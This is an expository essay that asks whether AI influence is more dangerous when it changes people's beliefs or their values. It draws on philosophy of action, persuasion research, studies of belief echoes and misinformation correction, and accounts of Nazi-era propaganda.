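# Is AI influence on people more dangerous through changed beliefs or through changed values?

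## Beliefs, values and what makes influence dangerous

Talking with an AI system can change what a person believes or what they care about. A chatbot changes a belief if it convinces a user that a vaccine causes an illness, and it changes a value if months of conversation leave the user less bothered by unfairness to strangers. Either change can lead to the same act, and preachers, political parties and advertisers relied on both long before computers existed.

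Here, a belief is a state of mind that represents the world as being some way and can be true or false. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake across many situations, with some weight relative to their other values. Influence works through the *belief channel* when it changes action by changing what a person thinks is true, likely or at stake. It works through the *value channel* when it changes action by changing what a person cares about, or how much. Both kinds of influence can be harmless. A doctor's warning works through the belief channel, and parents who teach a child kindness use the value channel. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person can inspect, and it can work through either channel.

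### How a belief and a desire produce an act

The usual starting point is the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The arithmetic directs him, but the wish to pay moves him to act. If he cared about neither the debt nor the money, knowing the sum would not lead him to do anything.

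Hume also concluded that a passion (his word for a desire or feeling) cannot be false, because it is not a copy of anything. Much of the comparison between the channels depends on this. He thought a passion could be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the person's judgement, and the desire gives way once they see it. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it delicious: "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." If a desire doesn't rest on a belief of this kind, there is no mistake to correct.

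Modern philosophers have refined this into the belief-desire account of action. Sinhababu, who defends it, holds that every action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits Michael Smith with a version in which desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango will go to the fridge or to the shop, depending on where she believes the mangoes are. She would go somewhere else if that belief changed, and might stay at home if her desire changed.

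On this account, beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit". In the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective's record says butter and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), built an argument on this metaphor: to have a reason that moves one to act is to have a goal, to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and to be in such a state is to desire. He also restated the metaphor more exactly as a test. A belief tends to disappear when the person is shown an appearance to the contrary, while a desire tends to survive it and push the person to bring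 about what they desire.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's test. Fred is sure it will not rain, and he stays sure even though he concedes that the black clouds look like rain. By Smith's test, his belief should give way. Sue supports a football team only until it starts losing, so she stops wanting it to win just when, by the test, her desire should endure. Sobel and Copp's deeper objection is that the test is circular, because an appearance removes a belief only if the person takes the appearance to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is already a belief.

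The objection counts against direction of fit as a definition, but less against the rough tendency, which is all we need to compare the two channels. Still, Fred's case is a reminder that many people hold on to false beliefs about the world that evidence could in principle correct. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon challenge the account in a different way. They hold that judging something good can move a person to act without any prior desire. If they are right, some beliefs motivate people as values do, and these cases need separate treatment because they don't fit cleanly into either channel.

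### Values, instrumental preferences and attitudes

"Desire" is still too broad a word. Some things people want for themselves, and others they want only as a means. An *instrumental preference* is wanting something only because one believes it leads to something one values. Its strength, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, rises with the strength of the underlying desire and with how useful the means appears. Take a voter who wants more prisons only because he thinks they reduce crime. Convince him that they do not, and he stops wanting them. He will say that he has changed his mind about what he wants, and so he has, but his values are where they were. (Plenty of wants are mixed. A father wants his daughter to do well for her own sake, and also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble.)

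Psychologists who study values look for the things at the bottom of such chains. Schwartz (2022), whose questionnaires dominate the field, describes values as goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. He distinguishes ten, including security, tradition, power, achievement, benevolence and universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of people in general. Almost every choice involves more than one value, and the trade-off between them guides what a person does. A change in values is therefore usually a change in *value priorities*, the relative weights a person gives them, and seldom the adoption of a wholly new value. Schwartz calls values "beliefs" bound up with feeling, but this is a looser use of the word, closer to "conviction", since ranking security above freedom can't be a factual error.

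An *attitude* is favour or disfavour towards a particular object. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives examples ranging from a mosquito to capitalism. Attitudes usually mix beliefs with values. In the debate over access to abortion, for example, one side appeals to freedom and the other to the sanctity of life, and each also holds beliefs about what would follow from a change in the law. A change in attitude therefore does not show whether beliefs or values changed. An experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe illustrates the difficulty. Kevin Blankenship and his co-workers tried to turn people against affirmative action. Attacking the value of equality changed attitudes to the policy more than attacking the policy itself, probably because people seldom hear their values questioned and have few defences ready. Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, so it is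 hard to learn from them about beliefs or values separately.

### Two kinds of persuasion in economics

Economists studying advertising and elections arrived at a similar division. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, sorts theories of persuasion into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the receiver believes. The receiver may be fully rational, or may make errors such as forgetting things, counting repeated information twice or overlooking the sender's motives. In preference-based models, a message changes behaviour independently of beliefs.

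The two families make different predictions. If messages work by informing people, they should work best on those who know least. In one study of a new yogurt, an extra television advertisement a week had as much effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought it. The effect on households that had bought it was about a fifth as large. If messages can also work without informing people, content that carries no information should matter, and people should sometimes go out of their way to avoid a message. Studies have found both. When a South African lender randomly varied its letters to former clients, adding a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand for loans about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. When fund-raisers hung a notice on the door a day before visiting, fewer people were at home.

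The photograph also shows that "preference-based" influence is broader than the value channel, since a picture on a letter changed nobody's values. DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that they stretch the term "preference-based" to cover everything that does not work through belief. They call the line between the two families blurry, because a picture may also steer attention and so affect what people come to believe. The value channel is the small part of the preference-based family in which the receiver comes away with different priorities.

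The distinction between changing beliefs and changing preferences matters for welfare. In the simple belief-based model, persuasion cannot leave rational receivers worse off if they know what the sender is after, because they can discount or ignore the message. That guarantee no longer holds when receivers fall short of this ideal or when persuasion changes their preferences. In one laboratory experiment, people guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for higher guesses, the guesses came out 28 percent higher, even though everyone knew about the incentive. When preferences change, the problem is partly conceptual, because it is unclear whether the old preferences or the new ones should decide if the person is better off.

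### A worked example: reporting a neighbour

Suppose someone suspects a neighbour and is deciding whether to report him to the police. Let *p* be the chance, in this person's eyes, that the neighbour is dangerous. Let *H* be the weight they give to preventing the harm, and *C* the weight they give to the wrong done to an innocent neighbour. They report him if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

(Strictly, the wrong occurs only if he is innocent, so *C* should carry a factor of 1 − *p*. With the numbers below this never changes the outcome.)

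At the start, *p* is 0.02, *H* is 100 and *C* is 10. The left side is 2, which is less than 10, so they do nothing. A persuader could get them to make the report in several ways.

| What the persuader changes | *p* | *H* | *C* | *p* × *H* | Reports? | Reports once the facts are corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 100 | 10 | 2 | No | No |
| The believed chance of danger | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |
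| The weight on wronging an innocent person | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The believed size of the harm | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Yes | No |

The first method is to lie about the neighbour. The lie raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.2, and the person now wants to report, because 20 exceeds 10. If a trustworthy source then corrects the lie and the person accepts the correction, *p* falls back to 0.02 and the wish to report disappears, as Hume's longing for the fruit did.

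The second method leaves the person's factual beliefs alone and weakens their concern for the innocent until *C* falls to 1. They then report, because 2 exceeds 1. Telling them that the chance of danger is only 2 percent won't change their decision, because they already believe that. The level of suspicion at which they act is *C* divided by *H*, which has dropped from 10 percent to 1 percent, so they will now also report neighbours whose chance of being dangerous they put between those two figures.

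The lower *C* also affects how the person treats people other than the neighbour. Suppose they hear a rumour about a colleague, think it 5 percent likely to be true, and give a weight of 40 to the harm that a warning would prevent. The product is again 2, so they keep quiet if *C* is 10 but pass the rumour on if *C* is 1. The lie about the neighbour would not have changed this decision. A change in real values may have even wider effects. Hanel and colleagues report experiments in which a shift in one value moved related values in the same direction and opposed values in the other. On Schwartz's map, someone who comes to care less about people in general would tend to care more about power or achievement.

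A changed belief can also have broad effects. Believing that people from a certain country are dangerous, for example, raises *p* for every neighbour from that country. This differs from a fall in *C* because one correction, if the person accepts it, lowers *p* for all of those neighbours at once.

The last row of the table is harder to classify because *H* combines a value (how much the person cares about each victim) with a belief (how many victims they expect). Suppose they first expect one victim, with a weight of 100. If a persuader convinces them that the neighbour means to poison ten people, *H* rises to 1,000 and they make the report, even though they care about each victim exactly as much as before and still think the danger unlikely. *C* also has a factual part. Someone who comes to believe that a police visit hardly matters to an innocent man will act as though they had stopped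 caring about him, but learning what such visits are really like can restore their restraint. An observer who sees only the report cannot tell whether the person's beliefs or values changed.

### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on influence mostly report their results in one of two units. The simpler is the percentage point. If 10 percent of an untreated group would report the neighbour and 15 percent of a treated group would, the effect is 5 percentage points, even though reporting has risen by half. The starting level and the number of people who received the message both matter when reading such a figure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in the published version of their review, adjust for them with a "persuasion rate", the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already doing what it asked:

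*f* = 100 × (*y*<sub>T</sub> − *y*<sub>C</sub>) / [(*e*<sub>T</sub> − *e*<sub>C</sub>) × (1 − *y*<sub>0</sub>)].

Here *y* is the share of the treated group (T) or the control group (C) that acts as the persuader wishes, *e* is the share that received the message, and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share that would have acted so anyway. In Chicago in 1924, a card reminding people to register as voters raised registration from 33 to 42 percent. The card therefore persuaded 9 of every 67 people who would not otherwise have registered, a persuasion rate of 13.4 percent. The gap between the persuasion rate and the raw effect can be much larger. If letters raise turnout by one point, but only a tenth of the treated group received one and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 percent.

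People usually hold beliefs and values to some degree, so researchers ask them to place themselves on a scale. The scales differ from study to study, so researchers convert shifts into standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of answers in a group. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a message that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to a position above about 58 percent of it. Readers can then compare a shift in belief with a shift in value, but a modest change will look large in a group whose members nearly all agree, because the spread is small.

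We can't infer much about people's behaviour from either unit without knowing their starting points. In the neighbour example, raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.09 is a big change of opinion but doesn't lead to a report, while a small rise from 0.09 to 0.11 does.

### Four criteria

"More dangerous" can mean several things, and the two channels may come out differently on each. Four criteria keep them apart.

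- **Ease** is how far a given amount of influence moves people, and at what cost to the persuader.
- **Difficulty of detection** is how hard it is for the person, or for an outsider such as a regulator or the system's developer, to notice that a change has taken place and where it came from. People are not reliable witnesses here. Hume observed that they easily mistake a calm desire for a conclusion of reason, because it produces so little feeling.
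- **Durability** is how long the change lasts once the influence stops, and whether it survives correction.
- **Harm when the influence succeeds** is how bad the resulting acts are, and how many people and situations they reach. It takes success as given, so that a channel which rarely works can still rank as the worse one when it does.

Influence can do great harm without lasting long. People may stop believing a false rumour about a neighbour within a week, but by then the police may already have arrested him.

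## Where belief change and value change run together

The neighbour example gave beliefs and values separate symbols, so it was clear which had changed. In practice, a change in one often changes the other. Suppose a woman who has fished since childhood reads the research on fish and comes to believe that they feel pain. She sells her rods and starts giving money to a campaign against trawling. She cares about fish now and didn't before, so it looks as though her values have changed.

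The simplest explanation is that her values haven't changed. She always cared about suffering, and she has learned that there is more of it than she thought. If she had never minded suffering, she would have read the research and kept fishing. Many moral disagreements may work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists disputes about the psychology of humans and other animals among the factual disagreements that could underlie moral ones.

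But the explanation can stop being true, because after ten years of campaigning she may have come to value fish for themselves. Suppose new research then convinces her that fish feel nothing. Her concern will fade if it still rests on her belief that they can feel, but not if she now values them for themselves. How a change began therefore doesn't determine what it rests on now, and her behaviour over the ten years would have been the same in both cases.

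A single belief about a person can change someone's priorities in every part of life. For example, a man might join a religious community because he is convinced that its leader knows how people ought to live. The leader teaches that obedience matters more than kindness to outsiders, and the man comes to agree. At first he holds the new values because he trusts the leader, and he would probably drop them if he caught the leader faking miracles. After years of habit and company, the values may no longer depend on that trust.

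How far he will follow the leader depends on his answer to a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which the encyclopedia restates for genocide: does God forbid it because it is wrong, or is it wrong because God forbids it? If he believes God forbids it because it is wrong, he has a moral standard of his own, and an order to kill would make him doubt whoever gave it. If he believes it is wrong because God forbids it, he has no such standard, and his restraint depends on how reliable his source is. This is one reason deference to authority is so prominent in accounts of Nazi Germany.

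### Judging that an act is wrong

A shopkeeper who has always overcharged tourists comes to think this is wrong. He has learned nothing new about tourists or prices. Philosophers would disagree about whether he has acquired a belief or a value, because they disagree about what moral judgements are.

On a view that goes back to Hume, moral judgements are not beliefs, because they give people some motivation to act and beliefs alone never do. The philosopher Charles Stevenson held that moral judgements express attitudes, so two people can disagree about the death penalty without either being wrong about a fact. This would explain why such disputes continue even when people agree on the facts. Two people may accept that executions deter nobody and still disagree, because one thinks death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes. On this view, the shopkeeper's values have changed.

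On the opposing view, moral claims are true or false, and the shopkeeper has learned a moral truth. Its defenders point out that people argue about morals much as they argue about facts, with evidence and inferences. They also offer two answers to Hume. Jonathan Dancy, McDowell, Scanlon and others hold that the belief that an act is wrong can itself produce the desire not to do it. David Brink denies that moral judgements always motivate. In his view, someone could see that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, and most people feel reluctant only because they were brought up to care about others. If either answer is right, the shopkeeper changed through the belief channel, though on Brink's account the belief would have had no effect without a value the shopkeeper already held.

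The encyclopedia also describes a hybrid view, on which a moral judgement normally combines a belief with a motivating feeling, though a person can have one without the other. People brought up to think gay sex is wrong may still feel an aversion to it after sincerely concluding that it isn't.

We can compare the dangers without settling this. A *moral judgement* here means a verdict that an act is right or wrong, which may rest on beliefs about the act, on values, or on both. Evidence can correct the part that rests on ordinary facts. The rest may also be true or false, but there is no agreed evidence that could show a person they are mistaken about it. Planting a false moral belief of this kind is therefore, in practice, much like changing a value.

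### Why choices cannot separate the channels

Watching what people do may not settle the hard cases. Decision theorists, most famously Leonard Savage in 1954, have tried to infer beliefs from bets. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) explains what goes wrong, using a case from Savage's correspondence with Robert Aumann. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

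Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. He knows that if she died he would enjoy everything half as much, including money. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets like a man who would value money equally whether she lived or died, and who puts her chance of survival at two in three. If her death would leave him caring about nothing, he would pay nothing for a bet that she dies, and a theorist who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks her death impossible.

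The difficulty is general. Expected utility theory multiplies the probability of each state of the world by what an outcome is worth to the person in that state. Let π(*s*) be the probability a person gives to state *s*, *u*(*x*, *s*) the worth of outcome *x* to them in that state, and *a*(*s*) any positive number chosen for that state. A second person whose probabilities are proportional to π(*s*) × *a*(*s*) and whose utilities are *u*(*x*, *s*) / *a*(*s*) makes exactly the same choices as the first, because the *a*(*s*) cancel. Economists call this the *identification problem*. It arises because utility may be *state-dependent*, meaning that the same thing can be worth more in one state of the world than in another.

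Baccelli shows that even when a person's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, we can safely infer only one thing about their beliefs from those choices. If the person cares what they would get should an event happen, they think the event is possible. We cannot infer which of two events they think is more likely.

The person deciding whether to report a neighbour is in the same position. After hearing the lie, they give the reasons for reporting a weight of 20 and the reasons against a weight of 10. Someone whose concern for the innocent has worn away gives them weights of 2 and 1. In both cases the reasons for reporting are twice as strong as the reasons against, at least on the simplified formula. If rougher policing tripled the wrong done to an innocent man, both people would stop reporting. An observer could not tell the two apart by varying these stakes.

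How they treat other people gives a clue, because only the hardened person also passes on the rumour about the colleague. The clue isn't conclusive, since someone who had come to believe that people in general are more dangerous than they look might pass it on too. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to draw on more than choices, for example on preferences about hypothetical situations. Outside decision theory, researchers usually ask people what they believe, or change what they believe and watch what happens.

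### The correction test

The *correction test* is a simple way to use such a change. It removes the false belief and checks whether its effects disappear too. Effects that disappear depended on the belief, while any that remain depend on something else, which may be a value. The test separates the two people in the neighbour example, because one would not report after learning the facts and the other still would.

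It works only if the belief is false and evidence can dislodge it. The woman who gave up fishing may be right about fish. We could then only ask her to imagine being wrong, and she may be poor at guessing how she would feel. The shopkeeper's new moral view and the believer's trust in God's commands contain little that evidence could correct.

People may also accept a correction but keep reasoning from the false claim. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment in which Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people a fictitious news report about a liquor store robbery. The report first said that the police suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew this. When asked afterwards why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some participants mentioned an Aboriginal language, although the report never mentioned one. Most participants could recall the correction when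 asked about it directly. *Would I lie to you?* notes more generally that indirect questions often reveal more reliance on a corrected claim than belief ratings do. An observer who relied on the ratings could mistake a surviving belief for a changed value.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that only the person's beliefs changed. If the religious follower drops his values when he discovers the fraud, the test correctly shows that they depended on a belief. But while he trusted the leader, he did put obedience above kindness, even in situations the leader never mentioned.

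### Belief echoes

The last hard case is hatred. A man hears that members of a minority have committed an atrocity, and he comes to hate the minority. He then learns that the atrocity never happened, but he still hates them. He may still partly believe the story. He may have rejected it but kept a vaguer belief that they must have done something to give rise to it. Or he may simply care less than before about what happens to them, in which case the lie changed his values and correcting it did not restore them.

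Political scientist Emily Thorson coined the term "belief echoes" for attitudes that persist after the claim behind them is corrected. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reported three experiments in which negative political information continued to shape attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. In the design described in *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), people read about a fictional candidate. Some read a false allegation that the candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon, followed by a correction, while a control group never saw the allegation. The first group rated the candidate lower than the control group did.

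Thorson proposed two causes. The first is that an accusation provokes a stronger feeling than a dry correction does, so the correction only partly reverses the drop in liking. People may also reason consciously that a candidate who attracts one false charge is probably guilty of something else. This second kind of echo is a new belief, so it would not count as a belief changing a value. Accounts differ on who is affected. Mickelberg and colleagues say that the felon story left an echo only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. In Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), the emotional kind appeared across party lines, and the reasoned kind was more likely when the false claim suited a person's politics.

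Two later experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts about invented politicians. Each participant saw some candidates who were accused and then cleared, some who were accused but not cleared, and some who were never accused. The analyses included 437 people in one experiment and 517 in the other.

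| When participants rated the candidates | Cost of a refuted accusation, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| After a short delay (20–30 minutes in experiment 1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After two days | not measured | 0.27 |

The figures are in standard deviations, measured across participants, of the gap between their ratings of cleared and never-accused candidates, which makes them hard to compare with effects from other studies. About half of the effect had gone within half an hour, and the rest was still there two days later. Forgetting does not seem to explain the effect. When Cohen and colleagues kept only the cases in which a participant correctly remembered which posts they had seen, including the refutation, the ratings still showed an echo.

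A retracted accusation does less lasting damage to an ordinary stranger than to a politician. Mickelberg and colleagues had people read 27 statements about a man called John, one of which accused him of something bad, such as an affair with his best friend's wife. After a retraction, the accusation still counted against him in only one of three experiments. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression did continue to affect people's judgements. Perhaps a false claim keeps its effect when it fits what people already think of a group, such as the mentally ill or the other party. If so, disliked minorities would be more vulnerable to false claims. But when Mickelberg and colleagues added supporting details to the stories about John, the retracted accusation did not consistently count against him.

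The study closest to the atrocity story is Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* It used the false claim that more than 20 percent of welfare recipients in Japan (the true figure is about 1.7 percent) are Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents whose families came to Japan under colonial rule. In the first of two experiments, 510 people spent up to ten minutes searching online about either this claim or an unrelated one on internet shopping. Afterwards, 26 percent of those who had looked into the welfare claim believed it, compared with 38 percent of those who had looked into the shopping claim. Yet those who had looked into the welfare claim felt colder towards Zainichi Koreans, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second experiment with 2,189 people had similar results.

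So beliefs improved while feelings got worse. The false claim's lingering effect may not be the cause, because searchers also came across a good deal of other hostile material, and the websites they found most informative were more often negative about Koreans than positive. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* offers a simpler reason why negative claims still affect people after being corrected. In that study, corrections reduced the effects of negative and positive claims by about the same amount, but the negative claims had influenced people more to begin with.

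These experiments measured attitudes to particular people and groups, not values, and mostly after a few minutes' exposure. A slightly lower rating for an invented politician is also much milder than hatred. Still, the experiments make the last hard case credible, because they show that feelings can persist after people give up the belief behind them.

### Motivated reasoning

Values can also influence beliefs through *motivated reasoning*, in which people handle evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, explains that they seek out and trust information that suits them and think up objections to information that doesn't. People may want a conclusion because of their values or because of loyalty to a party. If the effect were strong enough, changing a person's values would by itself produce the matching false beliefs, and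 facts would do little to correct them.

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people who read corrections that went against their politics became more convinced of the false claim. Later work has mostly failed to find this "backfire effect". Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it across many divisive issues, at times using Nyhan and Reifler's own wording, and found little sign of it. Guess and Coppock (2020) found none in three experiments designed to favour it. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which people move towards the evidence even on contentious subjects.

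The Japanese experiments show both the influence of motivated reasoning and its limits. Among people who had not looked into the welfare claim, about 50 percent of those who felt coldest towards South Korea believed it, against 23 percent of those who felt warmest. Dislike may have led to the belief or resulted from it. Among those who had looked into it, the figures were 26 and 25 percent, so ten minutes of searching nearly eliminated the difference. In the second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues told one group to look for information "as agreeable as possible", and belief in the false claim fell furthest in that group. They concede that this instruction may not have worked as intended. They also worry about a loop in which colder feelings towards a group make people readier to believe the next false story about it.

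Motivated reasoning therefore seems to bias beliefs more than it prevents them from changing. Attitudes may be harder to change than beliefs. *Misinformation and Its Correction* cites several studies in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but had little effect on which policies or politicians they favoured.

### What common survey measures capture

Researchers studying persuasion, including persuasion by conversational AI, rely mainly on four kinds of question. Each captures something different.

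| Survey measure | What it mainly captures | What else can move the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy | A belief | The wish to show loyalty to a group |
| Support for a policy | An attitude | Beliefs about its effects, or values, or both |
| Verdict on a moral dilemma | A moral judgement | Doubts about the facts as stated |
| Value questionnaire | Value priorities | Beliefs that make one value seem more urgent |

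Some people may answer a question about whether a conspiracy theory is true to show whose side they are on. Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans identical small falls in unemployment and inflation and mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. On a 100-point scale, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the party they opposed. They may have seen the economy differently or just answered as partisans, and the experiment does not show which. Ordinary people seem to be aware of the distinction. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo report three studies with 1,843 American adults. They found that people attribute one kind of belief to those tracking the truth and another to those who are, for instance, signalling to their group.

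Support for a policy is the most ambiguous of the four. An online appendix on the persistence of survey experiments describes an experiment on capital punishment in which evidence for or against the penalty changed both what people believed about it and whether they supported it. Some of their support must have rested on beliefs, since someone who supports the penalty only because they think murderers deserve to die would have had no reason to change their mind. Researchers who measure support for a policy should therefore also ask what people think it does.

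Dilemmas avoid part of this problem by stating the facts. If a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, a person who changes their verdict has probably changed how they weigh the lives or the act of killing. This inference isn't certain, because many people privately doubt that the five would die or that diverting the trolley would save them.

Questionnaires such as Schwartz's, in which people rate how much general goals matter to them, come closest to measuring values directly, but even these ratings can reflect beliefs. Someone who has just read a false report of a crime wave may rate security as more important than they did before. A researcher would have to correct the report and ask again to find out whether the person's priorities had changed.

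## The argument that false beliefs are enough to produce atrocity

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a regime can get decent people to commit or support atrocities by controlling what they believe about the world, without changing their moral commitments. On this account, Germans' values need not have changed much under the Nazis. We have no direct measure of how much they did change, because nobody surveyed Germans' values in both 1933 and 1942.

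Buchanan developed the argument in essays of 2002 and 2004 and returned to it in 2009. It has four premises:

1. Most people have ordinary moral commitments. They want to protect their families, stand by their friends and avoid hurting the innocent.
2. What these commitments lead them to do depends on their factual beliefs.
3. They take many of those beliefs on trust from people whom their society recognises as authorities.
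4. A regime can control who the authorities are and what they teach.

It follows that a regime can direct ordinary morality towards terrible ends.

Buchanan's main case is the racial doctrine of the Third Reich, which doctors, scientists and teachers taught as fact. A boy might hear from his biology teacher that Jews are a danger to the nation's health, then hear the same from the family doctor and read it in a professor's textbook. He can't test the claim, any more than he can test what they tell him about bacteria. Believing something because a recognised authority says so is called *epistemic deference*, and it is usually sensible, since anyone who believed only what they had checked would know very little. If the boy is also brave and loyal, he will volunteer against the supposed danger more quickly than a coward would. Buchanan, in *Philosophy and public policy* (2009), describes this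 as a vulnerability to having our moral powers exploited. He complains that philosophers who work on practical questions look almost exclusively for sound moral principles, which give little protection to someone whose facts are wrong.

There is good evidence that the Nazis controlled the authorities. A law of April 1933 excluded Jews from public employment. Johann Paul Kremer, an anatomist at the University of Münster, later lost a professorship because he had published a paper arguing that acquired deformities could be inherited, which contradicted Nazi racial theory. *Distortions of Normativity* (Pauer-Studer and Velleman, 2010) quotes his furious diary entry comparing his treatment to Galileo's. Doctors who accepted the regime's aims had great power. Physicians supervised six centres where, by a conservative estimate, about 70,000 ill and handicapped people were gassed. Most of the staff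 of the first large death camps in Poland came from this programme.

### Threat, guilt and necessity

Research on how governments justify mass killing supports Buchanan's second premise. Such campaigns have killed between 80 and 200 million people since the start of the twentieth century, according to Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022). He explains mass killing largely through claims about threat, guilt and necessity: the victims are dangerous, they have done something to deserve their fate, and nothing milder will work. People can accept these claims without holding any unusual values. Leader Maynard rejects the view of some scholars that ideologies cause mass killing by filling committed followers with hatred and extreme goals. He also rejects the reply from others that the killers rarely seem committed to any ideology and respond mainly to self-interest or social pressure.

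In the example of the suspected neighbour, a claim about threat raises *p*, the believed chance that he is dangerous, or *H*, the weight on the harm he might do. A claim about guilt lowers *C*, because *C* was the weight on wronging someone innocent. A claim about necessity rules out alternatives such as talking to him first. Evidence bears on all three claims, but it can't fully settle guilt. Even if some members of a group had committed a crime, no fact could show that their children deserve to die for it.

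In 1942 Major Trapp, who commanded a German police battalion in Poland, had to prepare his men to shoot Jewish women and children. He told them to remember that the enemy was killing German women and children by bombing Germany. The bombing was real, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had falsely claimed in a broadcast that June that Jews were behind it. Trapp's men surely already wanted to protect women and children, and he appealed to that wish, as Buchanan's argument would predict.

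Not all justifications for killing are factual claims. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) describes six recurring "justificatory mechanisms", including dehumanisation and talk of virtue. Calling a group vermin may express a belief about it, but it also encourages people to stop caring what happens to its members. Praising killers as heroes changes what people admire. Ideology therefore changes both beliefs and values, though much of what it supplies is false information.

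### Who can be a victim

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for the second premise. They think that everyone judges an act wrong to the extent that it seems to harm someone vulnerable, and that political opponents disagree because they hold different beliefs about who is vulnerable, which Gray and his colleagues call "assumptions of vulnerability". The rival view, Moral Foundations Theory, holds that liberals and conservatives rely on different basic moral concerns. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies in which assumptions of vulnerability usually explained the link between politics and moral judgement better than moral foundations did.

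An earlier version of the work, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, includes a study in which 932 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various targets were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. The last column below shows the correlation between these ratings and politics, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

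| Target | Average vulnerability | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| The environment, such as coral reefs | 4.06 | −0.36 |
| Marginalised groups, such as undocumented immigrants | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| The powerful, such as state troopers | 2.45 | 0.29 |
| The divine, such as God and the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 |

Another study asked 400 Americans to judge six acts. Liberals tend to condemn three, including the long detention of illegal immigrants, and conservatives tend to condemn the other three, including burning the American flag. Political orientation alone explained 31 percent of the variation in judgements for the first three acts and 21 percent of the variation for the other three. Adding the vulnerability ratings explained a further 11 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Politics still mattered, but its estimated effect fell by more than a third for the first three acts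 and by a third for the others.

These are correlations, so people may have decided what was wrong first and then picked the victims to match. One experiment suggests that beliefs about who is vulnerable can also affect moral judgements. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes how 506 people read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly than those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability.

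The ratings may not measure only beliefs. People who agree that immigrants are "especially vulnerable to mistreatment" may partly be expressing concern for them. The results for sacred objects also suggest this. Conservatives rated the Bible and the flag as more vulnerable than liberals did, and were also more likely to see them as in some sense alive. But seeing them as alive accounted for only about a quarter of the difference in vulnerability ratings. Reverence may explain some of the rest. The experiment has a similar problem, because writing about someone's troubles can arouse sympathy without teaching the writer anything.

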